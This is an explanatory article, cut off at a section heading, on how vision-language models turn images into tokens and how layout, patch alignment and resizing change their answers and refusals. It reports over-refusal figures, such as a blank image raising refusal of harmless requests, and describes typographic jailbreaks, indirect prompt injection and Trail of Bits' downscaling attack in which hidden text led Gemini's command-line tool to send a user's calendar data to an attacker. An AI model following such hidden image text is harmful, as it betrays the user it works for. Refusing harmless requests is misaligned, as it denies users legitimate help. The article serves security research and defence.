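# Image layout and spatial arrangement as an attack surface for vision-language models

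## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what a layout attack is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. People use them to describe photographs, extract figures from scanned forms, answer questions about charts and operate computers from screenshots. Software cuts the picture into small squares, a neural network turns each square into a list of numbers, and the language model writes its answer from those lists and the user's text. The position and size of objects, the division into panels and the words in the picture all affect those numbers, and can therefore change the answer. This gives someone who controls the arrangement of a picture some influence over what the model infers and what it refuses. Researchers treat this partly as a reliability problem and partly as a security problem.

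### From file to answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, uses one of the simplest versions of this design. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes it as a direct bridge from an existing image encoder, CLIP, to a language model. Later models add steps but keep the same order, from image encoder to language model.

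Before a model reads an image, software usually shrinks it if it exceeds the model's size limits. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, each block of 28 by 28 pixels counts as one visual token, and the limit per image is 4,784 tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 on the others. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so a model with the lower limit receives a copy shrunk to 924 by 1307 pixels. The software then adds an empty strip along the bottom to bring the height up to 1316, a multiple of 28.

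Other models divide the image into tiles. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o fit the image inside a 2,048-pixel square, reduce the shorter side to 768 pixels if it is longer than that, and cover the result with 512-pixel tiles. Each tile adds a fixed number of tokens, so the token count rises by a whole tile at a time. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts InternVL, a family of open models that also adds tokens by the tile, with Alibaba's open Qwen models, whose token count has grown in small steps with image size since Qwen2-VL.

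The vision encoder then cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, which are 14 pixels wide in Qwen2-VL and 16 in Qwen3-VL, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image 294 pixels wide and 196 high. Cut into 14-pixel patches, it has 294/14 = 21 columns and 196/14 = 14 rows, which makes 21 × 14 = 294 patches. The encoder takes the patches in order from the top left to the bottom right. Each colour patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which the encoder multiplies by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. The grid's position doesn't depend on what the image shows, so a patch border can run through the middle of a letter.

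These first vectors describe what is in a patch but not where the patch was, so the encoder has to add its position. In the standard design, it adds another learned vector for each place in the grid. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes encoding position in the vision encoder and again in the language model, where each visual token has height, width and, for video, time coordinates. Location is therefore a learned signal, and models use it imperfectly. OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and struggle with precise localisation, such as identifying the positions of chess pieces on a board. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate.

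Inside the encoder, attention lets each patch's vector draw on information from every other patch in the image. By the last layer, the vector for a piece of wall may hold information about the sign beside it. Some encoders limit this exchange to save computation. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL has layers that use windows 112 pixels, or eight patches, wide. In those layers, a patch draws only on patches in its own window.

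Most recent open models then merge neighbouring patches. In Qwen3-VL a small network compresses each block of two by two patch vectors into a single visual token and projects it to the vector size that the language model expects. Gemma 4 averages blocks of three by three, according to Google's *Vision understanding*, and the developer sets a token budget that determines how far the software shrinks the image beforehand. The same picture, 1,024 pixels square, comes out quite differently from one model to the next:

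| Model | Unit | Count for a 1,024 × 1,024 image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16-pixel patches, merged 2 × 2 | 1,024 visual tokens |
| Claude | 28-pixel blocks | 1,369 visual tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32-pixel patches | 1,024 patches |
| GPT-5.1 | 512-pixel tiles, after shrinking to 768 × 768 | 4 tiles, billed as 630 tokens |
| Gemma 4 (280-token budget) | 16-pixel-scale patches averaged 3 × 3 | at most 280 visual tokens |

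The OpenAI figures are billing rules, so they only hint at the network behind them.

Finally the language model receives the visual tokens in a row with the tokens of the user's text, and generates its answer one token at a time. Vo writes the probability of an answer t₁, …, tₙ given the visual tokens v as

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v).

Attention in this part of the model is normally causal, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the image precedes the question, the question tokens can attend to every visual token, but the visual tokens cannot attend to the question. The visual tokens are ordered from the top of the picture to the bottom, so those from the bottom can attend to those from the top, but those from the top contain information about the bottom only if the encoder has already mixed it in.

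Writing in an image reaches the language model as patches, like everything else in the image, and the model has to decode it because no earlier step converts it into text. Baek and colleagues looked for the attention heads (small units that control which tokens the model draws on) that do this decoding. When they disabled the 20 most involved heads in Qwen2-VL-7B, its score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, fell from 76.3 to 59.7. Disabling 20 random heads left it at 75.1. The heads overlapped only modestly with those that copy words from ordinary text, so the model seems to read pictured words and typed words through partly different mechanisms.

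### Why refusal may not carry over to pixels

That difference matters for safety because developers have taught refusal largely through text. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives an early account of extending refusal to images. The model inherited its refusals of typed requests from GPT-4. To cover images, OpenAI had GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases in an existing text dataset, replaced them with pictures from the web and trained the model on the result. In internal tests the model then refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. Outside the model, OpenAI added a text-recognition tool to extract words from images and a moderation system to score them. The training examples cover requests in which a picture replaces a phrase, so whether the refusal extends to a page of writing, a grid or a comic depends on how well the model generalises.

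Adding vision to a language model can also damage refusals that already work. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method in which developers freeze the vision encoder and update the connecting layer and the language model. If the new data contain no safety examples, the model can lose part of its earlier safety training. Safety datasets that pair images with text now exist, but *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) criticises them for mainly teaching a model how to respond, without marking what the picture contributed to the judgement. A model trained on these datasets may miss a dangerous detail in a picture, or refuse a harmless question because the picture looks sensitive.

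Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters for neurons that drive refusal. They found an average of 88 per model for harmful text, and suppressing these lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on text similar to the text used to find them. The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons, and suppressing those had no systematic effect. They also paired one fixed, neutral question with different images. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the image was a harmful picture and 89.2% when it was harmful writing. The refusal a model learned from text therefore seems to return, at least in part, once the model has decoded the writing.

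Other results suggest that refusal behavior transfers only partly from text to images. In *MMAligner* (2026), the refusal rate of four open models fell by 31.61% on average when a harmful request came as image and text together instead of text alone. Vagueness in the image versions probably doesn't explain the drop, since two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, judged nearly all the pairs to have the same intent. However, the average is a poor guide to current systems because it includes LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, older models that refused under 5% of the image versions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also fits partial transfer: pushing a model's internal activations in the direction associated with refusing text made it refuse more unsafe images, but also more safe ones.

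### What counts as a layout attack

A layout attack changes what appears in an image and where. The attacker may move or enlarge an object, reorder a row of pictures, split one picture into panels, or add text. A person looking at the image can see everything the attacker put there, but may not know why it is there.

In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker instead makes many tiny changes to pixel values that a person barely notices, usually by computing which changes push the model's output furthest towards a chosen result. *StructBreak* (2026) notes that these perturbations often transfer poorly between models and can fail after ordinary preprocessing such as compression. Computing them directly also requires access to the model's internals or a good substitute model. A layout attack needs an image editor and a way to query the model, and compression doesn't change how a collage is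 arranged.

Two kinds of layout attack rely on words. A typographic attack uses visible writing, such as a label naming the wrong object, to make a model misjudge what the image shows. A typographic instruction is a request or command to the model written in an image. Many papers, including *StructBreak*, also use "typographic attack" for harmful requests written as images, so their results are easy to confuse with results on mislabelled objects.

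Layout can cause three different harms.

A vision-language model can misread an image even when the request is harmless, and an attacker can cause the same kind of error that sometimes happens by accident. OpenAI reported in 2023 that when testers showed GPT-4V a set of state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first, in both orders they tried. OpenAI also reported that the model sometimes merged two neighbouring pieces of text in scientific diagrams into a term that does not exist.

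In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to answer a harmful request. The user arranges the image so that the request gets past the model's refusal training.

In the remaining case, the user is the victim. Someone else puts a command on a web page, in a document or on a sign, and the model follows it while working for the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this an indirect prompt injection, an attempt to use third-party content to redirect an agent beyond what the user asked for.

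A model should answer a question about flags correctly, refuse a jailbreak, and ignore a stranger's command while carrying on with the user's task. A model that refused every image with writing in it would stop some jailbreaks but be useless for reading documents.

### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. For jailbreaks, *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) defines it as the proportion of prompts for which a model produces harmful content instead of refusing. Refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

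Suppose testers type 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 90, gives harmful help on 6 and replies vaguely to 4, so the refusal rate is 90% and the attack success rate is 6%. The testers then put the same requests into image grids, and the model refuses 70, gives harmful help on 12 and misreads 18. Refusal falls by 20 points but attack success rises by only 6, because the model misreads most of the requests it stopped refusing. The testers also try 100 harmless requests in both forms. The model refuses 5 as typed text and 15 as grids, so the over-refusal rate rises from 5% to 15%. The grids make this model more likely to give harmful help and less useful for ordinary requests, and no single one of the three rates shows both effects.

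Published figures also depend on who grades the responses and by what standard. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response as a refusal or as compliance. For image inputs, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra instead reports safe completions, which are responses that OpenAI's policies do not disallow, so a safe answer counts as a success even if the model does not refuse. Astra generally did better on those tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results are not directly comparable with refusal rates from other studies.

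The choice of baseline matters as much, because a test that compares typed text with an image grid changes both the presence of an image and the arrangement inside it. On some models, the presence of an image alone has a large effect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, kept the typed request identical and attached a blank white image. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 16% to 13%. On a matched set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 percentage points.

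## How resizing and the patch grid hide or distort information

Resizing an image and cutting it into patches can each hide detail that a person can easily see in the original. The clearest evidence comes from artificial pictures of coloured squares, because researchers can change the squares' width slightly and record when the model answers incorrectly.

### When a grid lines up with the patches

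Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, showed models a square grid of cells, each filled with one of eight flat colours, and asked how many cells the grid had along each side. In most tests the right answer was six. The researchers had to tune the number of colours, because with too many a model could count the different colours in one row, and with too few it mostly guessed. They then varied the width of the cells and queried the model about 1,200 times at each width. A person can count the cells at any of these widths. Several models did much worse at some widths than at others, and the bad widths were evenly spaced.

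The reason is where the borders fall. Suppose that preprocessing turns a cell D pixels wide into one D′ pixels wide, and that the encoder's patches are P pixels wide. The grid and the first patch both start in the top-left corner. The borders between cells are then at D′, 2D′, 3D′ and so on, and the borders between patches are at P, 2P, 3P and so on. Every cell border falls on a patch border exactly when

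D′ = kP, where k is a whole number.

If patches are 16 pixels wide, a cell 48 pixels wide covers a three-by-three block of patches, each containing a single colour and no edge. With cells 50 pixels wide, the inner borders of a grid six cells across are at 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 pixels. Each border cuts through a row or column of patches, which then contain an edge that the encoder can detect.

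Neighbouring patches in an aligned grid still have different colours, and attention lets the encoder compare them. The patch colours alone are enough to redraw the grid perfectly, so Hu and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the aligned grid as erasing the border. The models seem to rely on edges inside patches when they count, and to make poor use of differences between patches.

As the cells get wider, the condition holds at P, then 2P, then 3P, so accuracy should drop at regular intervals. If the software leaves the image at its original size, D′ equals D and the interval is the patch width itself. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in five models:

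| Model | Cell widths at which accuracy dropped (pixels) | Inferred patch width |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | about 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |

The Qwen models are open, so their patch widths are known, and both inferred values match them. For the closed models, the evidence is statistical. The researchers compared accuracy at the multiples of each candidate width with accuracy everywhere else, then shuffled the scores among the widths to see how often a gap as large arose by chance. For GPT-4.1-mini, the best candidate was 16, with a p-value of 0.0001. The next best was 8, at 0.01, and half the multiples of 8 are also multiples of 16. The drops also recurred every 16 pixels when the grid had five or seven cells per side.

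Claude's result fits the 28-pixel blocks in which Anthropic counts visual tokens. These blocks are twice as wide as the inferred 14-pixel patches, as expected if Claude, like Qwen, merges patches two by two. The drops at 42 and 70 pixels, which are multiples of 14 but not of 28, suggest that the problem arises when the software cuts the image into patches, before any merging.

### Working out GPT-4o's settings

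GPT-4o's accuracy showed no regular drops at first, as one would expect from a model that resizes every image to the same size. If every resized image is S pixels wide, a grid six cells wide that fills the image has cells S/6 pixels wide, whatever their original width. Changing D then has no effect on the alignment.

Hu and colleagues got round this by placing the grid in the top-left corner of a larger black canvas, L pixels wide. The software now shrinks or enlarges the whole canvas by a factor of S/L, so the cell width after resizing is D′ = D × S/L. Setting this equal to kP gives

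D = k × PL/S.

The drops should therefore recur at an interval of T = PL/S, and dividing the canvas width by that interval gives S/P = L/T.

On a canvas 448 pixels wide, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at cell widths of 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels. These widths are 14 pixels apart, so the resized image is 32 patches wide (S/P = 448/14 = 32). This ratio predicts intervals of 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases 480, 512 and 544 pixels wide, and the researchers found all three.

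Different pairs of image and patch sizes can have the same ratio, so an image of 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches would produce the same drops as one of 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches. To decide between the candidates, the researchers used the fact that resizing an image twice changes it more than resizing it once. If they shrink an image to the size the model uses, the model's software doesn't resize it again, and the answer should usually match the answer to the original. If they pick the wrong size, the software resizes the image a second time and the answer changes more often.

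Pairwise comparisons of the candidate sizes favored 512 pixels. Between 512 and 448, only the 512-pixel copy got the same answer as the original on 320 images, only the 448-pixel copy did on 109, and the test could not separate the two on the other 771. The 512-pixel size also did clearly better than 480 and 544, while comparisons between the other sizes were nearly even. The resolution is therefore 512, and the patch width is 512/32 = 16.

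Part of this was already public. Most of the GPT-4o tests used the "low" detail setting, which shrinks an image's longest side to 512 pixels, according to documentation cited in *Using the Vision API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The experiment found the same number without using the documentation, which is good evidence for the method. It also found the patch width.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the software doesn't crop the image and treats height and width alike. If a service crops according to content, combines several scales or resizes at random, there may be no stable interval to find, and they say the right conclusion is then that the settings cannot be identified. They also set aside a few isolated drops that did not fit the pattern. None of the closed models they tested is a current flagship, so it isn't known whether the late-2026 models from OpenAI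 and Anthropic still miscount aligned grids.

### Why colours survive when borders do not

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the first grid experiment. It found that a grid is often easier to read when it aligns with the patches. The model had to write down the colour of every cell in a 512-pixel-wide image as a table of numbers. The instructions gave the number of rows and columns, so the model did not have to count them.

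The researchers also tested the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B separately from the whole models. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a small network, called a probe, to name the colour of each cell from the encoder's output. A probe can succeed only if that output retains the colour information. Both encoders divide the image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, which puts exactly one cell in each patch, the probes named every colour correctly.

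On denser grids, accuracy depended on how the cells overlapped the patches. Cells inside one patch were easiest to recover, cells touching a patch border were harder, and cells split by a border were hardest. This explains why accuracy peaked at 48 by 48 cells, where three cells fit across every two patches and the patch borders split 16 of the 48 cells along each side. With 47 cells per side, almost no cell edges line up with patch borders, and the borders split 31 of the 47 cells.

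The 64 by 64 grid aligns perfectly with the patches, with four cells in each, but the probes did worse on it than on some slightly misaligned grids, such as 62 by 62 and 65 by 65. Zhang and colleagues point out that every cell in the 64 by 64 grid touches a patch border, while the neighbouring grids include some easier cells that lie wholly inside a patch and raise the average. The probe may also account for part of the difference, because it stretches the encoder's 32 by 32 output to the size of the grid before predicting the colours.

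The two experiments are consistent because alignment affects a cell's content and its outline differently. Alignment gives each patch a single colour, so the colour reaches the encoder unmixed, but it also puts the border between two patches, so neither patch contains an edge. This helps in *Grid2Matrix*, where the model must report the colours, but hurts in Hu and colleagues' counting task, which seems to depend on the edges. Real documents require both kinds of information, since a table is hard to read if the model gets the cells right but loses the lines between them.

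*Grid2Matrix* also shows that a lot goes wrong after the encoder. On a grid of 12 by 12 cells in three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B as a whole named about 35% of cells correctly, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing, although its encoder still held nearly all the colours of much denser grids. Closed models did better but failed too as the grids grew:

| Model | Cells correct, 12 × 12 | Cells correct, 20 × 20 | Cells correct, 32 × 32 |
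|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 64.4% | 34.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100.0% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.2% | 87.8% | 38.5% |

The same detail can be easier or harder to recover depending on where in the image it appears. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, kept some accuracy in the top-left corner of dense grids but lost it elsewhere. The probes also found weak spots in the encoders that stayed in the same places regardless of grid size or number of colours. Some of these were present before the encoder became part of a vision-language model. Later training improved the encoders overall, raising Qwen's score on the 48 by 48 grid from 58% to 72%, but left several of the weak spots in place.

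### Shifts and resizing in ordinary pictures

Small changes in position also matter for photographs and documents, which rarely line up with the patches as neatly as a coloured grid. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, moved photographs sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the strip that left one edge round to the other. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. Across 560 images, at least one of eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 17%. A single shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's.

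These shifts change more than patch alignment, so the figures don't measure the patch effect alone. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that writing laid over a picture sometimes altered the relations between neighbouring visual tokens inside the model without changing the final answer, and attributed this to sharp strokes that interact with the patch grid.

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) distinguish two ways in which patches distort an image. Shifting the image changes which details the patch borders split. Compressing it packs more of the scene into each patch, so one vector has to represent more detail. They tested these effects on 1,000 benchmark images by adding white margins and by enlarging the images. A margin leaves the original pixels intact but can move them relative to the patches, and it adds empty tokens. Enlarging an image spreads the same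 content over more patches, until the image exceeds the model's limit and the software shrinks it again.

They then took the questions a model had answered correctly on the original image and measured how many it still answered correctly on the altered versions. Qwen3-VL-8B kept an average of 87% when the researchers centered the image in a larger white square, but only 68% when they enlarged the image itself. Pixtral-12B, an open model from Mistral, showed the opposite weakness, keeping 89% after enlargement and 71% with the white margin. When the researchers added margins in one direction only, which stretched the canvas into a long strip, Pixtral kept 52%. The strip contains fewer tokens than the larger square, so the drop probably comes more from the unusual shape and the positions it creates than from the amount of empty space.

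One comparison in the study suggests that patch alignment wasn't the main cause. In models that don't resize images, placing the picture in the top-left corner of the white canvas leaves its patch alignment unchanged, while centring it may shift the patches. Yet the models tended to do slightly better with the centred picture, so a learned preference for central content seems to have mattered more than alignment.

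Altering the images also corrected between 29% and 49% of the answers a model had first got wrong, depending on the model and the change. Llama-3.2-11B first got about half the questions wrong, but it got only 11.4% of all questions wrong in every version. Schild and de Melo take this as a sign that few errors reflect a real inability to reason about the picture. That probably overstates it, because a model that guessed afresh at each version of a yes-or-no question would also correct many of its wrong answers.

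In both these grid experiments and the tests on ordinary pictures, researchers asked only harmless questions and scored whether the answers were correct, so the results don't measure refusal. Poor reading could make a model less likely to refuse if it misses the harmful part of an image, or could make an attack fail if the model can't work out the request. Separating these effects requires tests with harmful requests.

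### Why preprocessing matters for security

Preprocessing determines which features of an image reach the model. An attacker who knows how it works can design an image to keep its meaning through preprocessing or to change meaning because of it.

Adversarial perturbations often fail because resizing scrambles them. Hu and colleagues designed perturbations that would survive GPT-4o's resizing but break up under Claude 3.7's. They counted an attack as successful when the model's description of the image named an object the attacker chose instead of the real one. The attack succeeded in 86.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 4.5% on Claude 3.7.

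GPT-4o was much easier to fool than Claude 3.7 in every version of the test, which accounts for most of that gap. Perturbations made by the same general method, without knowledge of either model's preprocessing, succeeded in 78.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 13.5% on Claude 3.7. Fitting the images to GPT-4o's preprocessing raised success on GPT-4o by 8 percentage points and lowered it on Claude 3.7 by 9. When the researchers fitted the images to Claude 3.7 instead, success there rose to only 18.5%, and the same images still fooled GPT-4o 62.5% of the time.

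Shrinking an image can also reveal a pattern that was not visible at full size, because the software computes each new pixel from several old ones. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used this effect to hide written commands in images that looked harmless at full size but contained legible text after downscaling. The attack worked on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, the Gemini command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In the command-line demonstration, the hidden text led the system to send a user's calendar data to an attacker. The system's connection to outside tools approved every action without asking the user.

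A person looking at the uploaded image cannot see what the attacker put there, unlike in a usual layout attack. Vertex AI Studio, one of the affected products, showed the user the original image while the model received the small copy.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a different technique. They generated 300 textured scenes containing hidden text, without tailoring them to any particular service's resizing software. An image counted as a success if the model did not report the text at 512 pixels but did after the researchers shrank the image. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336.

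These lower figures are more relevant for most uses, since Anthropic, for example, shrinks images only above a limit of at least 1,568 pixels on the longer side. The result doesn't rule out the earlier attacks, which Trail of Bits tailored to each product's resizing software. A model that reads hidden text also may not follow it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with web agents, which operate a browser for the user, the hidden text led to a relevant harmful action in 4.00% of cases for Gemini-3-Flash and 3.67% for GPT-4o, compared with 2.33% and 1.67% for the comparison images. On 300 cases, that is a difference of five or six actions per model.

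### Possible remedies

Hu and colleagues suggest randomizing preprocessing but did not test it. It should work against their own method, which needs a stable interval between drops. It might also help with counting. If the software moved an aligned grid by a random 0 to 15 pixels in each direction, the vertical borders would line up with the edges of 16-pixel patches only one time in 16.

Random resizing would make answers less predictable. The shifts that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested were of similar size, at up to 16 pixels, and for nearly a fifth of images, at least one shift changed the answer. A user who asked the same question twice could therefore get two different answers for no visible reason. Random resizing would also make it harder for an agent to click in the right place. Anthropic recommends that developers resize images themselves before uploading, so that the coordinates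 Claude returns match the image they have.

Averaging avoids that randomness. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a method that runs the same model with the patch grid in several positions and averages the predictions. *PPOM* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, using the original image and eight shifted copies. It pairs opposite shifts so that their effects roughly cancel. If moving an image slightly to the right raises a score, moving it to the left should lower it by about as much. The model has to encode nine images instead of one. The method averages scores for a fixed list of labels, which is simpler than combining nine written answers.

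Hu and colleagues also suggest cutting the image into patches with convolutional layers. A convolution applies a small filter at many positions, and if those positions overlap, a border between two of them still lies inside a third. This directly addresses the missing edges, and encoders with overlapping patches already exist. However, the developer has to train or retrain the encoder to use overlapping patches, and Hu and colleagues give no results for a model with this change. The change also wouldn't stop text from appearing during resizing, because the image is resized before it is cut.

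To prevent attacks that use hidden text, Trail of Bits advises companies to avoid downscaling images and to limit the size of uploads. If a product must change an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives. Some developers have adopted partial measures. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, and applies the same rule by default to the screenshots that applications return to its computer-use tools. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives an image's dimensions after resizing, but doesn't show whether any text has appeared. A preview would show the text, but only to someone who looks at it, and a person who has given an agent a long task is unlikely to check every image.

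Automatic checks can cover some of those cases. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary blurring, compression and random masking barely changed how often their hidden text succeeded: 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 68% without any defence. They then built a detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller copies and rejects it if text appears only in the small ones. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When they adapted the attack to the detector, the detector still cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It wrongly rejected none of 110 clean images, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 2% or 3%. The detector also has to process ten versions of every image.

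Some hidden text gets through even then, so Trail of Bits mainly recommends preventing any text in an image from starting a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

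## How position and neighbouring panels change a model's answer

Models gave different answers when researchers moved the same picture from one cell of a grid to another. But when other researchers shuffled a model's visual tokens into a random order, its scores barely fell. These results can both be right, because the vision encoder adds position information to the tokens before the language model receives them, and shuffling the tokens afterwards doesn't remove it.

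### Shuffled tokens keep their positions

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the shuffling test on LLaVA 1.5 7B. They put the encoder's 576 output vectors for each image in a random order before passing them to the language model. Accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and by 0.2 on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there. It fell by 2.74 points on GQA, which has more questions about relations between objects, and by 0.33 on CV-Bench 2D, which includes questions about left and right.

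Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens", without order. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain this result. When the researchers retrained the model to use a single visual token, the average of all 576, accuracy on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D fell by 8.5% at worst. That average can hold little detail about layout, so, as they acknowledge, many of the questions must be answerable without it. CV-Bench 2D also left little room for a drop, since the model scored only 56.6% before any shuffling. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, cite another test in which shuffling sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on artificial scenes, where the model can't guess the answer from what the objects are.

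Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced where models get information about an object's position. They showed five models pictures of three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. A probe trained on the encoder's output identified each object's place in the row almost perfectly. It also assigned positions to the empty background, in strips that lined up with the objects.

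That alone doesn't prove a model uses the information, so the researchers replaced the visual tokens of the left and right strips with tokens from the opposite sides of a second image. They chose this image so that the colours stayed the same and only the position information changed. Qwen2-VL-7B then named the square on the wrong side. Replacing only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change the answer, so the model seems to rely on position information in the background as well.

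They also removed the position information by replacing each object's tokens with tokens from an image in which the same object appeared alone in the middle, and the background with tokens from an empty image. Guessing among the three objects would be correct 33% of the time.

| Model | Coloured squares | Coloured shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
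| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The Qwen and Gemma models lost much of their accuracy but mostly stayed above chance. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that the language model's middle layers can rebuild some of the order when the encoder doesn't supply it. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy of 19% is well below chance, so the edit probably damaged more than position information in that model.

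Pixtral differs from the other models. Its accuracy on shapes rose when the researchers removed the encoder's position information, and swapping strips changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model. Its language model appears to work out the order largely by itself, which may explain why Pixtral was so much worse at the task to begin with. If so, shuffling the tokens should reduce Pixtral's accuracy more than the others'.

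In photographs, strengthening the encoder's position signal corrected some errors. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on left–right and above–below questions rose from 60% to 82%, but this is an upper limit because the researchers picked the best strength for each question. When they chose one strength in advance and tested it on new errors, it corrected 10 of 31 left–right errors and 8 of 21 above–below errors. Pushing in a random direction instead corrected 5 left–right errors and 4 above–below errors.

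Cui, Yang and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models by changing only the position code, the signal that tells the encoder where each patch is. They left every pixel alone but gave each patch the horizontal position it would have in a mirror image. On 383 questions about left and right, Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave the answer it gives for a truly mirrored image 93.2% of the time. The figure was 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Reversing the order of the visual tokens in the language model, from left to right, changed under 3% of answers in all three models. (This figure covers only questions that the model had answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored image.)

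With only two possible answers, some of these changes could come from confusion. But on a test with four options, 91.1% of the answers that changed in Qwen3-VL-4B went to the opposite side, compared with 3% to 12% when the researchers randomly scrambled the positions. Removing the horizontal position code reduced left–right accuracy to about 50%, which is chance.

An attacker who uploads an image can rearrange the picture but can't reorder the tokens inside the model. The encoder gives each moved piece a new position, so a model that copes well with shuffled tokens may still be sensitive to layout.

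### The same picture in nine places

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, measured how sensitive models are to such moves. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION, a large public collection of web images, placed each in a three-by-three grid with eight other images, and asked the model whether any picture in the grid matched the caption. They repeated this with the image in each of the nine cells, keeping the question and the set of pictures the same. This made 90,000 grids, each 840 pixels square.

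| Row of the grid | LLaVA-1.6-7B (left, middle, right) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (left, middle, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 75.7%, 77.8%, 71.7% | 81.9%, 80.0%, 81.7% |
| Middle | 71.0%, 65.9%, 68.4% | 83.8%, 81.7%, 83.6% |
| Bottom | 65.9%, 72.4%, 68.8% | 84.2%, 82.6%, 83.1% |

LLaVA-1.6's accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 77.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 80.0% to 84.2%. With 10,000 images per cell, the standard error is under half a percentage point, so chance can't explain either range. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models varied less, by 1.6 points for the 32B model and 3.2 points for the 72B model, although the 72B model averaged only 70.1%.

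The right answer was always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The test measures how often models report a match that exists, but not how often they report one that doesn't. This doesn't affect the comparison between cells, since the question was the same in each.

### Whether causal attention is the cause

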